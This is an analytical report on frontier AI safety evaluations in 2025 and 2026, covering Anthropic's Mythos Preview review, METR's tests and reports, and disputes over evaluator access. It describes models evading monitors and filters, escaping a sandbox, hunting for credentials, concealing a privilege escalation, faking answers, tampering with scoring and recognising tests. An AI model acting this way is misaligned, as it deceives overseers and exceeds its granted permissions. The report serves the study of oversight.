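On November 2 Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. METR published its findings on November 5. On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said in the system card that the model itself had probably not reached the threshold. The next day Anthropic announced in a new filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's future research.

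By then the policy covered a doubling of progress that Anthropic either observed or anticipated, according to *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report from Playtech.ro. METR's findings may have influenced the declaration, but before METR published them, Anthropic already expected to meet the threshold and had seen much of the underlying data.

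A forecast is useful here because safeguards take time to build. Suppose research will reach double speed in two months, the safeguards take six months to prepare, and measuring the speed takes 11 weeks, as it did for METR. If the company starts preparing them now, it will spend about four months above the threshold without them, compared with more than eight if it waits for the measurement.

But forecasts about AI research have often been poor. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Both underestimated the acceleration, which is the dangerous kind of error and a reason to prepare earlier. A forecast can also serve the company that makes it. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and a prediction that its models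 would soon transform research might attract investors as well as warn the public.

The February staff survey was a forecast too, since it asked what Opus 4.6 could do after three more months of work. Anthropic used that forecast to conclude that a threshold was out of reach, and the November one to conclude that it should act as though it had crossed a threshold. The second conclusion needs less evidence, because adding safeguards too early usually does less harm than adding them too late. Both forecasts would be more useful if Anthropic had published a probability and a date for each, so that others could later check their accuracy.

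It is harder to show that the November forecast changed what Anthropic did. On November 30 the company said it had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot verify the original training date, and points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October 26 filing. The November 10 declaration therefore cannot have caused that delay, although the expectations behind it may have.

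## Claude Mythos Preview and the 24-hour review before internal use

Anthropic had already used a shorter pause of this kind before it promised a 14-day wait in November 2026. In February it kept an early version of Claude Mythos Preview out of its staff's coding agents for 24 hours while a team looked for signs that the model might act against the company. The model passed, and staff began to use it widely. Over the following weeks it searched for credentials it had not been given, shut down other employees' work and, in rare cases, hid what it had done. In April Anthropic decided to give the model only to selected partners, for a different reason.

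### Why Anthropic made its own staff wait

With earlier models, staff could start using a snapshot as soon as test results during training suggested it was ready. They could use it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and changes files, runs commands and can work for long stretches without a person approving each step. A misaligned model with that access could leak secrets or tamper with the code used to train later models.

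Anthropic changed this practice because Mythos Preview had become much more capable during training. For 24 hours, only a small testing group could use the first deployable version, and other staff could not run it in agentic tools.

### A dozen checks in one day

People from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran roughly a dozen quick assessments at the same time. The table lists the ones Anthropic describes.

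| Check | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| A scaled-up automated behavioural audit | Misbehaviour in simulated conversations |
| The same kind of audit with evaluation awareness suppressed | Good behaviour that depended on recognising the test |
| Tests of the ability to evade safeguards | Whether the model could carry out a secret task unnoticed |
| Checks for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance | Dangerous abilities that the model was hiding |
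| Tests of reasoning without written steps | How much the model could plan without leaving a trace |
| A replay of a week of real prompts from internal coding work | Behaviour on the tasks that staff actually set |
| A review of recent behaviour in training | Cheating and other surprising actions |
| Attempts by security specialists to make the model steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys | Willingness to commit the worst breaches |

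Anthropic used interpretability here mainly to check another test, as it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It later published a fuller version of the suppression experiment, also on an early version of the model. The researchers suppressed three patterns in turn: recognising a test, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users' harmful requests. The rate stayed below that of Claude Opus 4.6 with nothing suppressed, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

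That is reassuring about the simulated conversations but less so about long working sessions. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate report on the danger of the model acting on its own, researchers did not use suppression in the most realistic audit sessions, which gave the model real tools on isolated computers. The company also had no direct evidence that suppression would reliably expose a model that misbehaved only when it believed the situation was real.

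The team combined its findings into a single recommendation, and research leaders reviewed it before lifting the block.

### What the review found

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, meaning aims of its own that the model pursues across many situations. The model refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure. In one test, it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of obeying it. The team recommended going ahead with internal use.

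It also reported some warnings. The model sometimes claimed to have completed steps that it had made up, and knowingly submitted incorrect proofs to hard mathematical problems. It could reason more without writing anything down, and it was meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing.

The model's ability to evade monitoring deserved particular attention because monitoring would be one of the main protections once staff had the model. In one set of tests, earlier models reasoning at length had almost never completed a side task without the monitor catching it. Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time, according to Anthropic. That rate is low, but the monitor was weaker in the first weeks of internal use, when it judged the model's actions without first reasoning about them. A METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking the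 system found that about half of the medium-effort strategies largely failed against that version, compared with three-quarters against the later one. The best strategy beat both versions almost every time.

### What happened in internal use

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it stopped all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. While preparing code for a staff member, it posted the material publicly on GitHub, which the person had not wanted. It also inspected the memory of running programs and found credentials for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's API.

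In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model did so, and the researcher received an unexpected email. It also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. It did not reach its own weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems.

Anthropic's automatic monitoring of internal use gives a rough idea of how common such behaviour was. The rates are upper limits, measured per completion (a single response from the model).

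| Behaviour | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction | Less than 0.01% |
| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Less than 0.01% |
| Clear dishonesty, such as planting a security flaw in software under analysis and reporting it as a discovery | Less than 0.0002% |
| Putting confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open | Less than 0.0002% |
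| Slipping instructions to an AI judge that had rejected the model's work | Fewer than 10 cases |

These per-completion rates understate the risk over a whole session, because an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a session with 500 completions would have about a 5% chance of including an attempt to get around a restriction. The monitoring system also failed to alert a person on two occasions when the model inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Its first stage flagged both incidents, but its second stage did not pass them on.

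In response to what it learned, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised the model for gaining extra permissions, destroying things while cleaning up and going beyond what the user had asked. Anthropic says it did not copy the situations in which the incidents had occurred, so any improvement there would have to come from the model generalising. In Weiss's terms, this was clearly instrumental use, because the evidence changed the model. The final version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake, but the company saw no clear case of it covering up what it had done. By then, some outside pilot users had also worked with the earlier versions.

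### Why the review missed it

In a retrospective, Anthropic concluded that the review had not tested the model hard enough in long agentic sessions, which worried the company most. The AI system that runs the audit cannot easily simulate a very long session convincingly. The worst behaviour was rare, so testers would have needed a great many transcripts to see it. Keeping the testing group small protected the company but reduced the variety of tasks. The 24-hour deadline also encouraged people to look for the most blatant failures. Anthropic added that the team should have rehearsed on an earlier snapshot to avoid having to fix its tests during the review.

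If the model is dishonest in 0.0002% of completions, a test with 10,000 completions has a 2% chance of including a dishonest one. To have a 95% chance, the team would have needed about 1.5 million completions, all from tasks as likely to elicit dishonesty as real ones.

More computers could have produced more completions in the same 24 hours, but not the variety that comes from hundreds of people doing their own work. Replaying real prompts came closest to that variety, but those prompts presumably reflected what staff had asked of weaker models. Once staff had Mythos Preview, they gave it more access and checked on it less often. A longer review would therefore have helped with some of the problems, particularly the rushed choice of tests, but would have done little about others.

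Anthropic's full audit has a similar weakness. For one exercise, researchers trained a model to insert bugs into code, but only after it had worked through several sessions that shared a memory file. The audit had succeeded in three earlier exercises but did not detect this model. The system that monitors internal use detected it.

### Signs of concealment inside the model

After the incidents, researchers examined the model's activations for signs of what it represented while misbehaving. They used learned features and a newer tool called an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. Its descriptions can include false details, so Anthropic gives more weight to ideas that recur at many points in a transcript.

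In one session the model lacked permission to edit certain files. It found a way to run code with greater privileges by inserting it into a configuration file, and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave a plausible reason for the deletion, which was to keep later file comparisons clean. But features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active as the model ran the clean-up, and the verbaliser described it as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

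Here the white-box evidence added something that the text did not settle, but it added less in another case. The model had been told not to read the database records containing the answer to its task, but an overly broad search returned the answer. It submitted the number and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". It wrote this in its reasoning, so anyone who read the transcript could have seen the deception. The activations did help distinguish the accidental search result from the deception that followed, because no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search.

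A third case shows the risk of reading too much into a feature's label. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the filter. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. The model may have represented that it was bypassing a check without representing this as wrong.

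The researchers also ran steering experiments. In a session where the model had searched for credentials, amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching because the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, apparently because the idea of searching no longer came up. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common. A developer could not make the model safer just by suppressing such a feature, and would have to test the effect in each setting.

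Most of this work explained incidents that Anthropic already knew about. Two transcripts with cover-ups cannot show how often the same features are active in innocent sessions, and a feature for deception may be active when the model is only reading about deception. To use features for detection, the company needs a way to remove such false alarms. It tried one during training, in which an AI system grouped transcripts where a chosen feature was unusually active and discarded the harmless groups, and researchers read the most worrying of the rest. This turned up a case in which the model searched its computer for the files used to grade it. White-box analysis is therefore somewhat useful for choosing which transcripts to read, though Anthropic has not shown how much it misses.

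### Recognising tests without saying so

Anthropic also used the activation verbaliser as a new way to estimate how often the model suspected a test without saying so. Researchers applied it just before each of the model's replies in the automated audit, and an AI grader checked the output for descriptions such as a simulated safety evaluation. The researchers excluded scenarios that openly mentioned testing.

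Anthropic reports that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. A transcript here appears to be a single conversation as the model experienced it, and one investigation can include several. Of individual replies, 7.6% showed that the model recognised a test, usually without saying so, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. More than half of investigations contained some unstated recognition, though this may be partly because some investigations closed with conversations in which the auditor talked openly about evaluation.

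The measurement is uncertain in other ways. A separate probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. Anthropic had not applied the method to earlier models, so it could not tell from the 29% whether the problem was getting worse. Anthropic also saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores in the scenarios that aroused the most suspicion and its scores in the others.

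Signs of silent recognition were much rarer in real work, appearing in only seven of about 2,700 replies across 465 Claude Code transcripts. Anthropic therefore relies mainly on monitored internal use to address the worry that a model behaves well only in tests. This is awkward because the evidence the company trusts most about the safety of internal use becomes available only after that use begins.

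### Whether the review was worth having

Anthropic thinks it was, and has said it will repeat the review. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, calls the review an important detail that had been overlooked.

The review was a short delay in exchange for protection against a blatantly dangerous model. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the model would readily sabotage the company or steal its own weights, and an 80% chance that the review would catch such a model. The review would then be worth a day's delay if the resulting harm was at least 125 times as bad as losing that day. A theft of the weights could easily be that harmful.

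Passing the review was much weaker evidence about rarer misbehaviour. If the chance of occasional reckless behaviour was 10% beforehand, and 95% of reckless models and 98% of careful ones would pass a one-day review, the chance after a pass would still be 9.7%. Anthropic learned almost nothing on this point, and afterwards staff gave the model wider access than they had given its predecessors. The company admits that it was unaware of the level of risk when it first deployed these early versions internally.

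The review was worth having, but giving staff broad access so soon afterward was the weaker decision. In Anthropic's defense, it seems that the company needed internal use to discover the problem, that it was monitoring that use, and that the damage was manageable. But staff could have used the model for real work for the first week or two on machines without live credentials, with a monitor that blocked suspicious commands before they ran. Anthropic did have some sandboxing and blocking filters in its most autonomous tools, but the model sometimes got past them.

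### The February risk report

Internal use of Mythos Preview began on February 24, the day version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Anthropic's first risk report, published with the policy that month, discussed no model more capable than Opus 4.6. The policy requires such a report to cover an internal model if the company determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to hold the first 24-hour review before internal use, so it is fair to ask why the report left the model out.

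The answer depends on when Anthropic made that determination. On February 24 the model had just passed its review, and the incidents in wider internal use had not yet happened, so the company could reasonably have thought it too early to say that the model posed significant extra risk. If it had reached that conclusion that day, its 30-day limit for publishing an analysis would have expired on March 26, twelve days before the system card appeared.

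Anthropic may well have followed the letter of its policy, but readers who took the February report as an account of the company's current risks got an outdated picture. A sentence saying that a much more capable model was entering internal use would have corrected it, though it would also have given competitors useful information.

### The decision to restrict access

Anthropic based its April decision on much firmer evidence, from tests of the model's ability to attack software. Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited a set of known Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview exploited them very reliably, though the test left out some of the browser's defences. According to Anthropic, outside testers found that it could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulated industrial system and found no new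 way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

A working attack proves that a model can produce one, whether or not it suspects it is being tested. So the company did not have to base its case on an absence of bad behaviour, as it had in February. It also did not need to know what the model tended to do unprompted, because the main danger was that criminals would use it.

Restricting access made sense under the release rule because it kept much of the benefit while excluding many of the people likely to cause harm. The partners could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic did not automatically block the partners' cybersecurity requests, because filters would have hindered legitimate defenders. To limit misuse, it relied on its choice of partners and on monitoring with probes on the model's activations. It also advised the partners not to use the model where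 a reckless action could cause harm that was hard to reverse.

Anthropic deserves credit for restricting the model's release when its scaling policy did not require it. But the policy also had a gap, because it did not require a restriction for the ability that worried Anthropic most. Different leaders, or the same leaders under more commercial pressure, could have released the model to everyone without breaking the policy.

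On June 9, about nine weeks after restricting access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar underlying ability, for general use. It gave vetted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic found Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. In Fable 5, a probe reads the model's activations in all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a second AI system, which can block them. When an exchange is blocked in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Limited access to Mythos Preview had given Anthropic time to build and test these safeguards while its partners started on the repairs.

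### Later checks at Anthropic and OpenAI

After its retrospective, Anthropic planned to rehearse future reviews and to run more tests inside the tools that staff use. By the time of Mythos 5, its audits included isolated computers with copies of the company's code, and Anthropic says the model seemed to have trouble distinguishing these from real use. The company still relied heavily on a pilot of internal use. During that pilot, Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview had. In at least one case, agents that shared resources used aggressive tactics against one another while trying to finish mathematics problems.

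Anthropic's 14-day wait, announced in November, covers only using a new model to develop later ones, but it would give testers time for sessions lasting several days. How much they learn will depend on how varied those sessions are and who is allowed to use the model in the meantime.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI requires a safety review before employees can use a model. Both reviews are difficult because researchers must judge how a model will behave in real work before it has done any.

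Neither check covers harm a model does during the tests, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic also disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the incidents made it less certain.

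## Outside evaluators working to a launch date

The companies' own staff carried out the reviews before internal use. Outside evaluators usually get access later, when a launch may be only weeks away. METR, the non-profit that criticised Anthropic's staff survey, tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, GPT-5 that August and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR more information over this period, but METR's main measurement became less reliable.

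### Three tests before launch

That measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. METR gives the model many tasks and fits a curve of the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the time a person needs, h the horizon and β how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

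| | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 15 days | 3 weeks | Not stated in METR's report |
| Access | Earlier snapshots and some of OpenAI's own results | Written reasoning in some tests, and the key background information METR asked for | Final model, a "railfree" version, full written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire |
| Time horizon | 1 hour 30 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes | From 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats cheating |
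| METR's conclusion | No sign of significant catastrophic risk | Three serious risks unlikely, with some margin | Unable to fully automate AI research |

According to OpenAI, o3's time horizon was longer than METR had projected from past trends. METR also found the model cheating in about 1% of attempts. One task was to make a calculation on a graphics chip run faster, and in 5 of 24 runs o3 tampered with the scoring, for instance by changing the timer so that it recorded almost no time. METR counted successful cheating as failure. It saw no sign in o3's outputs that the model was underperforming on purpose, but such behavior might not have been visible there. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it had used only simple scaffolds and expected more effort to produce higher scores.

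METR sent OpenAI an interim report about GPT-5 on August 1, according to Sato, a member of METR's staff. OpenAI released the model six days later. METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, to seriously mislead them or sabotage their work, or to copy itself and keep running outside human control. OpenAI reports that METR expected this to hold for a successor too, if it improved on GPT-5 no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3.

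METR's tests could not support all of this alone. An AI monitor read the reasoning from 789 runs and found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance. But people who read some of it found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test and changed its approach, and in one run it named the exact METR task. METR thought that faking the results undetected would have required an unlikely leap in ability. To rule out such a leap, it gave OpenAI what METR calls an "assurance checklist". OpenAI answered that:

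- it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities;
- training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- the model's abilities were in line with the computing power used to train it;
- it knew of no results that contradicted METR's, and no technique that would drastically improve the model's performance.

METR said the background information from the developer made it much more confident than in earlier evaluations. This confidence was reasonable if the developer's answers were accurate, but METR relied on them for facts it could not establish with its own tests.

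### When cheating decides the score

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three estimates of its horizon:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
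| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The range in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a success can overstate the model's ability, but counting it as a failure can understate it, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

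METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, so METR concluded that it could not fully automate AI research. In June 2026, with better access than it had for o3, METR therefore based its main conclusion largely on OpenAI's own measurements.

METR also drew some comfort from the fact that OpenAI had caught and reported incidents of Sol misbehaving in internal use, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thought this meant OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. It added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

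This argument is sensible, but it makes the evidence hard to use in a release decision. If seeing more misbehaviour and seeing less can both be worrying, a developer needs some other way to tell an honest model from one that is careful to hide its misbehaviour. METR said that a traditional pre-launch test could not settle this, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems. Noticing bad behaviour also does not necessarily prevent it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the month after METR's report.

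### From months to days

On April 11, 2025, five days before METR published its results for o3, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers got six months with GPT-4, but sometimes less than a week with newer models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes one tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

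The newspaper's sources also complained that OpenAI had promised to fine-tune versions of its models to see how far someone could push them towards misuse, but had done this only with older, weaker models. They said it also ran some tests on snapshots that it then trained further. OpenAI answered that those snapshots were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

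METR's 15 days with o3 were longer than the shortest periods in the report, but much shorter than six months. Elapsed time is a crude measure, since a computer can do overnight what once took people weeks. Automation helps less with work that depends on people, such as reading transcripts, following up odd results or building better tools for the model. METR's remark about simple scaffolds suggests that it had to cut this work short.

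### Whether the tests affected a launch

Neither OpenAI's summaries nor METR's report on Sol describes a launch that changed because of METR's findings. Different findings might have changed one, but there is no public evidence of what OpenAI would have done.

Delaying the launch might not have done much to reduce the risks METR was studying. METR noted that if it had found GPT-5 dangerous, the best time to act would already have passed. A model that sabotages research can do so as soon as staff use it, and thieves can steal its weights before the public knows about it. METR therefore recommended assessing these risks before or during training, with a margin for further progress.

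Outside reviewers had a clearer effect on gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI fine-tuned as an attacker might. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing the reviewers its methods and results. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it changed the fine-tuning process in response and explained publicly which recommendations it had rejected. These reviewers joined while OpenAI could still change its method, whereas METR tested o3 and GPT-5 after OpenAI had made the important decisions about training.

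### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

For Claude Opus 4, METR examined the argument in Anthropic's risk report instead of running new tests on the model. The report assessed the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work or otherwise act on its own in ways that led to a catastrophe. It argued mainly that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

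METR's official review began on August 20, 2025, three months after Anthropic released Opus 4, so it could not have affected that launch. By the time METR published the review on October 28, Anthropic had also released Claude Sonnet 4.5. But METR had time to read confidential material and ask several rounds of questions. It also got permission to discuss an early snapshot of Opus 4 with Apollo Research, which had advised against deploying that snapshot.

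In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main disagreement was over what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would have had to plan any lasting deception without visible reasoning, which seemed too hard for it. METR replied that hiding a bad motive, or recognising a test, might be simple enough to become a habit during training. A model with such habits could do well on Anthropic's alignment tests and leave little evidence of why it did well.

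METR made a similar objection about cheating. Anthropic had trained the model against the cheating it caught, which could have taught the model to cheat more discreetly. Anthropic's main evidence against this was that the model's mentions of cheating in its reasoning had fallen at the same rate as cheating in its code. METR saw no clear reason why a model learning to hide its cheating would show a different pattern. METR also found that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison the training data of later models.

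Anthropic revised parts of its report after METR asked for details about its claim that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out.

OpenAI gave the same kind of assurance in its checklist for GPT-5. That assurance may well have been correct, but Anthropic's error shows that a company can be wrong about its own model, apparently in good faith. An evaluator with three weeks before a launch has less chance to discover such an error than one with ten weeks and no deadline.

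METR still could not check Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. Those estimates helped to rule out a surprising leap in ability. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to test whether their accounts matched. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistency.

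After Claude Opus 4.6 was released, METR reviewed the February 11 and March 3, 2026 versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on the model. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again doubted that the alignment tests were sensitive enough. Evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests, and they had missed some minor misbehaviour found in other ways, so they could have missed more. METR (2026) also thought several of the report's supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments.

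METR was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against frequent, obvious misbehaviour, but weaker evidence against sabotage, which might take months to show and which a model would presumably attempt where few people were looking. A reviewer who had to give a verdict by the release date would not have had this evidence.

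### Assessing companies between launches

METR tried another approach from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their full written reasoning. The companies also told METR how their staff used and monitored AI and how fast the AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed which confidential facts it could disclose, and published a joint report in May.

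In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one very hard to find or shut down.

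METR assessed the agents' means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete some software projects that would take people weeks, but did much worse when they needed stealth or strategic judgment. To assess motive, METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment and relied more on actual incidents. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the job or appear to have finished it, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

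To assess opportunity, METR drew partly on its researcher's successful attacks on Anthropic's monitoring. If the monitoring had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, it would have caught those attacks almost immediately. Current models have to write out their reasoning to plan anything that complicated, so METR thought it would be very hard for them to carry out similar attacks. That conclusion rested partly on what the companies had told METR about how their models were built.

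The main advantage of this approach is that METR could examine models already in use inside the companies, without waiting for a launch. An evaluator who waited for the launch of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, would have missed the weeks of internal use in which most of the incidents occurred. METR also had time to combine evidence from all four companies, and the companies had less reason to press for a quick answer because no product release was on hold.

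The disadvantage is that the results are less specific. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and let them anonymise confidential information, so a reader cannot tell whose monitoring was weakest. The conclusions also describe February and March, and METR expected larger and tougher rogue deployments to become more plausible within months. An executive deciding on a particular model in June could not simply apply those conclusions. The approach is even less suitable for assessing misuse, where the danger depends on what one model can do for outsiders and how well its safeguards work.

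A developer can combine periodic assessments with evaluations before each launch. The periodic assessments can establish facts about training, security and monitoring that change slowly, and evaluators can use the few weeks before a launch to find out what has changed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated some of its answers from the spring exercise, so METR did not have to start from scratch. Combining the two does not solve the main problem with the Sol evaluation, which was that METR had no reliable measure of what the model could do.

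### Who grants access and approves the text

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for these evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the results. But a company can choose not to invite an assessor back, and METR can do little of this work without access.

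Companies have also controlled what evaluators publish. OpenAI's contracts require assessors to submit their work for written approval, according to excerpts the company released in November 2025. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR understood the review of its Sol report the same way and changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. Anthropic reviewed METR's text on Opus 4 under a similar informal understanding and asked for no changes.

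The contract excerpts pose a more serious problem for anyone trying to learn whether evaluations affect launches, because they treat an unreleased model's outputs, and any work an assessor produces by using the model, as confidential. If an evaluator's findings persuaded OpenAI to abandon a model, the evaluator might need OpenAI's permission to say so. The public record could therefore consist mostly of evaluations that ended in a launch, even if other evaluations had prevented one.

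METR's agreements for the spring 2026 exercise gave the companies no right to approve the joint report, though they could withhold their own confidential information. A company could also leave at any point before approving the disclosure of that information, and METR would not tell anyone. Readers therefore cannot know whether another company took part and withdrew. METR disclosed that it had pushed back on relatively few redactions and had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. Disclosing these choices helps readers judge the report, but the choices still made it somewhat kinder to the companies than it could have been.

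### The dismissals of October 2026

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

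Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said the company had cited her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

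OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including that it keep its promise to bring in outside assessors. METR declined to comment, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

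The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. OpenAI has not said exactly what the researchers did, perhaps for legal or privacy reasons. The researchers may not know everything the investigation found, and they have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal. They may also have been dismissed for different reasons, since Wang's account concerns email rather than evaluators.

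The dismissals can discourage other employees from talking to outside evaluators, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Someone who does not know what Korbak did wrong cannot tell which conversations with METR are safe. The three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls this an important early test of the company. OpenAI would probably have endorsed the researchers' recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them.

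OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on November 16: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In September, Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such an employee could not explain to Apollo that one of the company's assurances was wrong without OpenAI finding out. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that no standards for such arrangements exist yet,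 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

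## GPT-6 Astra released and GPT-6.1 Astra shelved

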